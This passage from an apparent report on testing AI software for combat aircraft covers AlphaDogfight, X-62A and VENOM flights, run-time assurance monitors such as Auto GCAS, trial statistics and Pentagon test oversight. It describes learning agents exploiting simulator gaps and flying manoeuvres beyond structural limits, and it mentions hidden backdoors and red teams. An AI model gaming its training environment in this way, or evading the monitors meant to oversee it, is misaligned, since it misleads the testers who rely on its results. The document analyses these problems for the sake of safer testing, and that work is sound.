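- Before the first flight, the software runs fast enough on the aircraft's own computer, and the crew can switch it off even if it has frozen.
- Before the intended aircraft, flights on the substitute agree with the simulator's predictions, and the team can explain every case in which a pilot took over.

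The team repeats a test on the intended aircraft if the result depends on the airframe, such as how tightly the aircraft turns or which directions its radar covers.

Have Remy, a 2025 US Air Force project on evading missiles, followed much of this order. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin built dozens of AI agents (programs that steer the aircraft) and ran them through simplified missile attacks with randomised conditions. The best agents moved up from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation. Students from the Air Force Test Pilot School then sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they were about to experience. At least five agents reached the last phase, which consisted of about six flights on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it.

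Randomising the simulated jet's properties, such as its weight and response time, guards against software that has only learned the quirks of one simulator. If an agent has learned to handle these variations, the real jet should fall somewhere within their range.

These are developmental tests, which check whether a system works as designed. Operational tests are needed to show whether ordinary users can fight with it under realistic conditions, because flights by test pilots on a test range cannot show this.

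### AlphaDogfight, 2020

In August 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated one-on-one dogfights between F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated programs from seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, flew with a joystick and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Against other software, Heron's program scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times.

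*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the trials' rules and the program that came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of its nose. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

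The runner-up learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that score higher. It consisted of several specialised flying programs and one that switched between them as the fight developed. It also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so Heron's program was not the only one to win by that margin.

But the simulator gave the software the opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise, and even its remaining "health", which no real aircraft could measure. Pope and colleagues call the simulation high-fidelity, which is a fair description of how the F-16 moved but not of what a real F-16's crew or computer would know in a fight.

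The result was evidence about the "manoeuvre" row of the wingman table, but not about finding or identifying an enemy, because the simulator had already done both. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before Air Force pilots would hand over control in combat.

### The X-62A flights

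AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put software trained by machine learning into a real jet, the X-62A, in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists the four teams that supplied programs: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The jet made several flights over several days against simulated adversaries, using simulated weapons. A safety pilot on board could take control.

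The programme skipped a planned intermediate phase on smaller aircraft, which its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said saved a year or more. This was reasonable because a pilot could take over the X-62A, a safeguard that a small uncrewed aircraft would have lacked. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal.

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). An Air Force release gives the same number of flights and says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights (Kohler, 2024).

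In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finally had the aircraft approach nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers the distance in a little over a second, so the safety pilots had very little time to correct a mistake.

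Officials did not disclose who won. Hefron told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show a way to test such agents safely in air combat, and the flights are good evidence that this can be done. They do not show that the software outfights human pilots in real aircraft, because the only public scores come from the simulator.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, lists what the X-62A tests left out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the aircraft, according to the manufacturer's December 2025 announcement, reproduced in The Aviationist (2026). With a radar, later tests could require the software to work from imperfect measurements.

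### VENOM, longer-range combat and the Navy's target drones

DARPA's dogfighting flights had depended on a single, unusual aircraft. In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the ordinary fleet for the first time under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) explains that engineers fitted a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot in the cockpit flips a switch to change between human and AI control. Testers can still rely on the F-16's long safety record when the AI is off, because the core software is the same.

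*AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that VENOM began ground tests and simulation in 2024, made flights to establish airworthiness in June 2026, and gave an AI agent control in July. If the AI had flown first, the team could not have told whether an unexpected movement came from the agent or the new equipment.

The VENOM jets now serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which develops software for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range. At that distance, aircraft fight with radar and missiles, and the software must act on partial and uncertain information about an enemy. The software will fly on crewed F-16s before the programme transfers it to an uncrewed combat aircraft (Wertz, 2026, *AIR*). The programme's manager told Shephard that tests will progress from one aircraft to several (*AI-controlled F-16s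 advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and longer-range combat as the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the outgoing programme manager, was more guarded in DARPA's July announcement, saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in modern warfare.

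The US Navy tests autonomy software on cheaper substitute aircraft. On 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two of the Navy's BQM-177As, jet-powered drones that normally serve as targets, off Point Mugu in California, according to the Navy's account in Southern Maryland News Net. Led by a virtual F/A-18 fighter, the drones defended patrol areas against two simulated adversaries. In August the Navy and Shield AI had tested only the control laws and basic behaviours.

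A target drone suits this work because the Navy can accept losing one and nobody is on board. The flights also used a standard interface that the Navy intends to share among future uncrewed aircraft. The same mission software could then move from the BQM-177A to a later wingman, and some of the evidence could still apply, such as evidence that the drones respond correctly to an order to guard an area. But a different aircraft turns, accelerates and senses differently, so the Navy would have to repeat any test that depends on those qualities. A test with virtual enemies also cannot establish that the software "can handle real-world conditions", although the Navy says that substitute aircraft ensure this.

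The word "flight" covers tests with very different mixtures of real and simulated parts:

| Test | Real | Simulated | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | The human pilot in the final | Aircraft, opponents and guns | Dogfighting with perfect information |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Modified F-16 | Opponents and weapons | Software can control a real jet |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Modified F-16; crewed F-16 as opponent | Weapons | Software can manoeuvre near a real opponent |
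| Have Remy, 2025 | Modified F-16 | Incoming missiles | Evasive manoeuvres transfer from simulator to jet |
| BQM-177A, December 2025 | Two target drones | Leader and both opponents | Two drones can carry out a leader's order |
| VENOM, July 2026 | F-16 from the ordinary fleet | Not stated | AI control works on a standard jet |

### Run-time assurance and the F-16's ground-collision system

The X-62A could safely fly lightly tested software because a better-understood backup was ready to take over. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the jet's safety-trip system let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. The general method is run-time assurance, in which a simple, separately verified monitor takes control when complex software, or a human pilot, is about to breach a safety limit.

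Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method through the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, known as Auto GCAS. Its purpose is to save a pilot who has passed out or lost track of the ground. In outline, it works like this:

1. The system reads the jet's position and motion and compares them with a stored map of the terrain.
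2. It calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
3. If that path clears the ground by a set buffer, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged.
4. If the path cuts into the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

The trigger depends on whether an escape is still possible, so a jet can dive steeply without setting it off. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a wall. Two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, the car has not hit anything, but it is too late to brake. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 45 metres per second (about 100 miles per hour) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 127 metres. A monitor would leave the driver in control at 200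 metres from the wall and brake just before the remaining distance fell to 127 metres.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering, because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

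To find out what pilots would regard as interference, a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system is not a nuisance if it intervenes after that point.

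The Air Force installed Auto GCAS on F-16s in late 2014, 19 years after that study. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2019 the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025).

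Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as a transparent system watching over a human who does the complex task. When such a system supervises an AI pilot, a program that nobody can fully verify does that task instead. Hobbs and colleagues see a large advantage in this arrangement because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre, and that work gets no harder as the main software grows more complex.

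The X-62A has flown a newer version of the idea, though with a human in the role of the untrusted pilot. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report five flights in September 2024 with 14 test points. Their monitor blends commands instead of switching abruptly. It sends the aircraft (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the command for a safe turn. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1, which gives the safe turn more weight. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the monitor kept the jet within both limits.

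Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but in the g-force test the jet exceeded its 4g limit by fractions of a g. Their simplified model of the aircraft had predicted no overshoot. The excess was harmless, but it illustrates a warning from Hobbs and colleagues that a mathematical guarantee of safety holds only as far as the model matches the aircraft.

A monitor also has to be good enough for the pilot it supervises, whether human or software. If a monitor catches 98 per cent of dangerous situations and a human pilot gets into one once in 10,000 flights, the two together fail once in 500,000 flights. With software that gets into one once in 100 flights, the same monitor lets through one failure in 5,000 flights. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main software but cannot replace that confidence.

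The method works best for limits such as altitude, distance or the edge of a patrol box, which a sensor can measure and for which a safe response exists. A monitor on the imagined wingman could block a missile release if another aircraft was within 5 kilometres of the target. The monitor could not easily catch a false identification, because it would need a better identification system than the one it was checking.

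### Simulators that make software look better than it is

AlphaDogfight's simulator had no rules to stop the software from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports, citing Hefron, that the programme added such rules shortly before the live flights. The software that won 5–0 had also not yet learned the safety rules pilots follow in training fights, according to The Washington Times (2024). A human F-16 pilot has spent years learning both sets of limits and might respect them out of habit even in a simulator.

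Reinforcement learning makes this kind of error worse. Training favours whatever earns a high score in the simulator, even a manoeuvre that would damage a real jet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Combat Evolution software learned through "billions" of simulated fights, which gave it many chances to learn such manoeuvres.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes early X-62A flights in which pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved at the next tests. Shield AI is describing its own product, but it admits that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one".

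To turn left, one agent in Have Remy banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been a good way to dodge the missile, or it may have exploited a weakness in the missile simulation. The flight could not show which, because the missile was still simulated. Randomised training would not necessarily help, since engineers can randomise only the features they have thought to vary.

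Recording the simulator's prediction before each flight lets the team measure the simulator's error. For example, if the simulator predicts a turn radius of 900 metres and the jet needs 1,100, the team can correct the model for the 200-metre difference. When the team has no prior prediction and only adjusts the simulator afterwards to match the flight, the match is weak evidence that the simulator will predict the next manoeuvre correctly.

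### Safety pilots who hide faults

Because a safety pilot prevents accidents, test flights may not produce the clearest evidence that the software is unsafe. Suppose an aircraft flies 20 times without a collision, but on three of those flights the pilot takes over because the aircraft is getting too close to another jet. Those three takeovers are more relevant to an uncrewed version than the lack of collisions, because each could have ended in a collision without a pilot aboard.

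Kohler reports that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the 2023 dogfights. This is better evidence than the absence of an accident, since a pilot could have prevented an accident by using the switch. Kohler does not say how often pilots took over during the rest of the 21 flights. In Have Remy, a run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded its safety limits, and the crew then took the controls. A count of completed runs would therefore mix successes with failures unless the team recorded how each run ended.

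Some takeovers are unnecessary, because a nervous pilot may act early. Testers can check by replaying the moment in simulation with the software left in control, though the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Automatic monitors, like pilots, can hide software faults by stepping in, which is a good reason to adopt Auto GCAS's requirement to record data on every activation.

The crew can also do work that the software will later have to do alone. In Have Remy, the pilots took off by hand, chose the scenario, started the agent from a tablet and landed. The flights so far provide no evidence about take-off or landing under AI control, or about whether an agent would recognise an incoming missile on its own.

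### Software that changes after its tests

The 100,000 changed lines of code average nearly 5,000 per flight. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the team retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the result the next morning. This was a sensible way to do research, but it means that the 21 flights tested a series of different programs, and the last version may have flown only once or twice.

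Retraining is harder to check than an ordinary software correction. A programmer who changes one line of code can usually trace which functions depend on it. Retraining a neural network adjusts many of its internal values, so an agent that has learned to close in more gently may also behave differently when it is low on fuel, even though nobody intended it. Lockheed Martin says its engineers tested updates within hours during Have Remy and sent them to the X-62A "with confidence that the system would perform as expected". A few hours of simulation can justify some confidence, but mainly about the situations the engineers thought to simulate.

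Run-time assurance solves part of this problem. If the monitor and its recovery manoeuvre stay the same, earlier evidence that they keep the aircraft above a minimum altitude still applies to a new agent, at least in conditions the monitor's model covers. A fleet of armed wingmen would also depend on the agent's tactics and its identification of targets, and earlier evidence about those does not carry over as easily.

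A programme can limit how much updates weaken its test record by freezing a version before the tests that will support a permission. After any later change, it can rerun a fixed set of simulated cases, including every past failure, and repeat the flights that the change could affect. Many updates will not trigger a new senior review, so the test team will often be the only body that examines them. An official who reads that a system has made 21 flights should therefore ask how many the current version made before deciding how large a permission those flights can support.

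## How much testing a given permission needs

Testing for a permission must include enough trials to rule out failure rates that would be too high for what the machine may do. If a single, unchanged program had made all 21 X-62A test flights without a failure, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a program that fails on one flight in eight. If the final version had made only two of the flights, also without a failure, its record would be consistent with failure on three flights in four.

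### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails a single trial with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and it succeeds in all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, a missile that fails half the time has a 1 in 64 chance of six successes in a row.

Testers commonly ask how high p could be before a clean record would need luck that occurs only one time in 20. That value of p solves the equation

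(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and statisticians call it the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, a team needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1 trials, which rounds up to 299. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
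|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Six live firings without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of 39 per cent, though they do not suggest the rate is that high. The shortcut 3/n gives too high a figure, 50 per cent, because it works well only when the failure rate is small.

If one trial fails, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. The team must then include the chance of exactly one failure, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

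The team has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, but extends the test to 4,740 trials when one occurs, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. If engineers correct the fault during the test, the later trials test a different program from the earlier ones.

Demanding a perfect record can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials fails a tenth as often as a 1-in-1,000 requirement allows, but a test that permits no failures in 2,995 trials would reject it about 26 per cent of the time. A test that permits one failure in 4,740 trials costs more, but would reject the same system only about 8 per cent of the time.

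### How harm sets the tolerable rate

The formula gives the number of trials needed for a given failure rate, but someone has to choose that rate. The choice should depend on how much harm a failure would do and how often the machine will have the chance to fail.

An unnecessary evasive turn burns fuel and takes the imagined wingman out of position for a minute. A squadron might accept one such turn in every 20 flights, and 59 flights without one would be enough to show that the rate is lower than that.

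A missile fired at a friendly aircraft could kill its crew. Suppose the air force expects its wingmen to release 2,000 missiles during a war and wants at most a 10 per cent chance of even one friendly-fire shot. The failure rate per release then has to be below about 1 in 19,000, and showing this by trials alone would take about 57,000 trials without a failure. No air force could fire that many missiles in tests. The air force could instead permit fewer releases, keep a pilot approving each one, or find evidence other than live firings.

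Harm also affects how certain the software should be before it acts. Suppose losing the jet is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary turn. If m is the probability that a missile is coming, and turning always works, the jet should turn when 99m is greater than 1 − m, or when m is above 1 in 100. Most of its turns could be unnecessary even when the software is working properly.

For a missile release, by contrast, firing wrongly is worse than failing to fire. Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft is 99 times as bad as letting an enemy escape. The software should then propose a shot only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that the target is an enemy. The ratio of 99 is invented, and many commanders would set it much higher if the friendly aircraft had a crew.

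A single success rate does not show how serious each failure was. A wingman that made 19 unnecessary turns and fired once at a friendly aircraft in 1,000 trials would have a 98 per cent success rate. The turns might be acceptable but the shot would not be, so the team should set a limit for each kind of failure.

It should also count only the trials in which that failure was possible. If a friendly aircraft came near the target in 12 of 299 clean flights, only those 12 flights are evidence about friendly fire. They give an upper bound on that failure of 22 per cent per encounter, compared with the 1 per cent obtained by counting all 299.

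How a system is tested can also depend on the harm a test could cause. In a March 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life. An uncrewed aircraft over an empty range can attempt a manoeuvre that would be too dangerous with a crew aboard, although a crash would still waste money and time.

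### Why clean trials can be worth less than their number

The bound assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble the system's eventual use. Military tests often break both assumptions.

A team might make 300 passes against a target drone by flying 30 on each of ten days. The weather, the drone and the sun's position barely change within a day, so if the software fails only under a certain kind of light, all 30 of that day's passes may succeed or fail together. The team then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In practice, the 300 passes are equivalent to somewhere between ten and 300 independent trials, and the team can increase that number by spreading the passes over more days, places and targets.

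More trials do not help with conditions that the team never tests. Suppose smoke hides part of the target in 5 per cent of wartime engagements, but the team runs every test in clear air. After 2,995 clean trials, the software could still fail whenever there is smoke, so its overall failure rate in wartime could be just over 5 per cent. The team can either test in smoke or exclude smoke from the permission.

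Even carefully planned testing will leave some gaps. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter on Department of the Air Force (DAF) testing in a 2023 US National Academies report, calls it "a certainty" that deployed AI models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A test record therefore has to show what the system does when it meets something unfamiliar, such as whether it labels a new type of aircraft "unknown" or picks the nearest match from its list.

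The average error rate from random trials can be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in combat, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails. Software might misidentify only one in 1,000 randomly chosen views of an aircraft. But if an enemy discovers that a certain paint pattern causes the error, the software could misidentify every aircraft with that pattern.

The main report, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), recommends that the Air Force use red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then test systems against the attacks they discover. It warns that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones, and that current tests may miss a hidden "backdoor" until an enemy triggers it. The report also notes that much of the research on such attacks may overstate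 the threat, because it assumes that the attacker has free access to the AI model, which ordinary military security would probably prevent.

A red team's results cannot be used in the formula, because the team chose its trials to cause failures. If 40 skilled attackers fail to fool a weapon, that is encouraging, but no equation converts that result into a wartime failure rate.

### Retesting after an update

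If every monthly software update required 2,995 new trials, testers would have to complete about 100 a day, which would make such frequent updates impossible. Counting trials of earlier versions in full would avoid this retesting, but it would assume that the update changed nothing important.

Comparing the old and new versions of a system on the same cases can show how much of the old version's record still applies. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two make different decisions, so its failure rate is at most the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement.

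Suppose the old version passed 2,995 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. Testers then run both versions on 10,000 recorded cases and find no disagreement, which gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the rate of disagreement. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's failure rate at no more than about 0.13 per cent. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the sum is at least 90 per cent, not 95.

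If the versions disagree in 40 cases, testers can examine those 40 first. The new version may be right in all of them, since engineers usually update a system to correct mistakes.

This comparison works best for single decisions, such as identifying an aircraft in an image. It is harder for flying, because one different turn puts the aircraft in a different place and changes the situations it meets afterward. Testers then have to rerun whole flights in simulation and repeat some of them in the air. The recorded cases also have to represent the conditions in which the new version will operate. Agreement on cases recorded over a desert is little evidence that an update will work in the Arctic.

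The National Academies' chapter similarly calls for evaluating a retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones that prompted the retraining.

### Reducing the number of live trials

The imagined air force cannot fire 57,000 missiles, but it can combine fewer live firings with other evidence. Each way of combining them depends on an assumption that the team has to check.

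A computer can simulate a million engagements overnight. But a real engagement can fail where the simulated one succeeded, so the real failure rate may exceed the simulated rate by as much as the rate at which the simulator wrongly predicts success. To show that this rate is below 1 in 1,000 by counting matches and mismatches, the team would need to compare 2,995 live engagements with their simulations, so simulation would not reduce the number of live trials.

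Measuring how close a trial came to failure gives the team more information than recording a pass or a fail. The imagined wingman must stay at least 150 metres from the crewed fighter. Suppose its closest approach averages 210 metres over 30 live passes, with a standard deviation of 15 metres. The limit is then four standard deviations below the average, so if the distances follow a bell curve, the jet would break the limit about once in 30,000 passes. If the team recorded only that all 30 passes succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 10 per cent.

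However, thirty passes cannot show that the bell curve still holds so far from the average. A rare sensor fault might cause a near collision that the curve does not predict. Simulation can help explore such faults if the simulator correctly predicted, in advance, the distances measured in the 30 live passes, and if engineers have separately checked its model of the sensor.

Earlier evidence can also replace some live trials. Crewed jets may have fired the wingman's missile for years, and those firings are relevant to the "guide" row of the authority table. Bayesian statistics can include them by starting with a stated judgment about the failure rate and updating it as results arrive. If the earlier firings justify a starting judgment equivalent to 2,000 clean trials, the team needs 995 more to reach the 1-in-1,000 bound.

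It is difficult to decide how much the earlier firings should count. If the missile has new seeker software or the wingman launches it at a different speed, the team might count 2,500 old firings as only 1,000. Someone has to defend that discount, and the team should choose it before seeing the new results because otherwise it could pick whichever discount lets the missile pass.

Testing by condition can save the most trials when the dangerous situation is rare and testers can create it deliberately. Suppose a friendly aircraft is near the target in 1 per cent of engagements, and a friendly-fire shot is possible only then. If testers set up 29 such encounters and none ends in friendly fire, they have shown that fewer than 1 in 10 do. The rate over all engagements is then below 1 in 1,000, which would take 2,995 trials to show by sampling engagements at random.

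The argument now depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, so the team has to support it with evidence from exercises or earlier wars. In a crowded air battle, a friendly aircraft might be nearby in 30 per cent of engagements. The same 29 trials would then show only that the overall rate is below 3 in 100. A commander can keep the original estimate valid by suspending the permission when the airspace becomes crowded.

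Testers can also choose trials that cover combinations of conditions. Six factors, such as weather, altitude and jamming, with three settings each have 729 possible combinations, but about a dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. These trials efficiently find faults that occur when two conditions coincide, but a dozen trials without a failure do not establish a low failure rate.

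### What official guidance asks for

No published US guidance sets a number of trials for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's main document for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, took effect in December 2024. It requires testers to define adequacy criteria for each system and to explain why they expect it to perform across the full range of conditions in which troops will use it. A fixed number of trials would be simpler to enforce, but a number high enough for a missile release would be needlessly high for an evasive turn.

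Much of the manual concerns keeping the tests independent of the developers. Developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers must also hold back a second set that the developers never see. This second set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. Without it, developers could keep adjusting the software until it passed the known cases, and passing the tests would no longer be evidence of how the software handles new ones.

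Testers also need access to what the developers built. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods for testing AI do not suit the Pentagon because separate organisations develop and test its systems. To reduce this problem, the manual says purchasing contracts should give testers access to the training data, the models and the details of how developers trained them.

The measures it lists include precision, the share of the software's positive identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Precision depends heavily on the mix of aircraft in the test. Suppose software recognises 99 per cent of enemy aircraft and wrongly labels 1 per cent of other aircraft as enemies. If half the aircraft in a test are enemies, its precision is 99 per cent. If only one in 100 is an enemy, its precision falls to 50 per cent, meaning that half the aircraft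 it labels as enemies are friendly or civilian. Deciding whether to grant permission to attack therefore requires test data that represents real operations.

The manual requires a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria that trigger new operational tests. Test plans must also state when and how often developers will retrain the models, including during the tests, and which earlier tests they will repeat. Testers should support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs poorly. Each programme has to decide how large a change must be to trigger retesting.

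The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, such as images of known aircraft. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It would therefore cover an identification program trained on labelled images, but not a dogfighting agent trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaDogfight's runner-up. The department intends to extend the manual to reinforcement learning and generative AI when test procedures for them mature.

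The exclusion accurately reflects the state of the field, but it leaves a gap in the rules for wingmen. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon however it was trained, so the gap concerns only how to test. The Pentagon's developmental-test office also acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

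In 2023, the National Academies found that the Pentagon's operational-test office had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI, a gap that the 2024 manual partly filled. They also wanted the Air Force to replace the traditional sequence of developmental tests, operational tests and then fielding with testing throughout a system's life, because AI systems keep changing. Instruments on fielded systems would record how performance changes. The National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for such testing and recommended appointing a senior official with the authority to create one.

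Progress on wider test policy has been slow. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 13 recommendations, including to involve testers earlier and make more use of "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of particular systems. GAO said the Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. In August 2026 members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations.

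### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The services' own agencies plan and carry out operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the plans for programmes on an oversight list and evaluates the results independently. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly performing weapons. It can question assumptions that programme managers have an incentive not to challenge, such as whether 300 similar passes should count as 300 trials.

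Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support agility or efficient use of resources. He argued that these functions affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. The memo limited the office to 30 civilian posts, ended its contractor support and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

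Published counts of the office's earlier size differ. A letter from members of both armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut.

Posts at the Pentagon's testing office fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to totals from a staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the reorganization order, 82 of them civilians. The section that covers air warfare, and so presumably uncrewed wingmen, fell from 14 posts to 4, then rose to 6.

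The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes the drop to several factors. According to the lawmakers' letter, which quotes GAO's findings, the remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a faster purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding.

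GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a more favourable account, stating that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations. The lawmakers complained that by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

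Funding fell more slowly than staffing. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. For 2027 the department requested $112.4 million, about two-thirds less than in 2026. The budget table does not include a reason for the reduction. The lawmakers asked the department to explain how it calculated the savings estimate in the 2025 memo.

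The old arrangement plausibly duplicated some work, since the services already run their own tests. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove a critical independent check. More trials can't easily replace that check for autonomous weapons. A service can accurately report 2,995 trials without a failure and still be wrong about the failure rate if nobody outside the programme asks how similar the trials were, which conditions they left out and which version of the software they tested.

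## Phasing in the wingman role

The uncrewed wingmen of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme have taken over functions in roughly the order listed in the imagined wingman's table. Software began flying the aircraft in 2025, began carrying out tactical orders in February 2026, and launched a missile on an operator's command in July 2026. The Air Force has reserved the decision to release a weapon for a person throughout. It ordered both designs into production about a month before either had fired a missile, so the production decision is weak evidence of what commanders will eventually let the aircraft do.

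### First flights and first mission software

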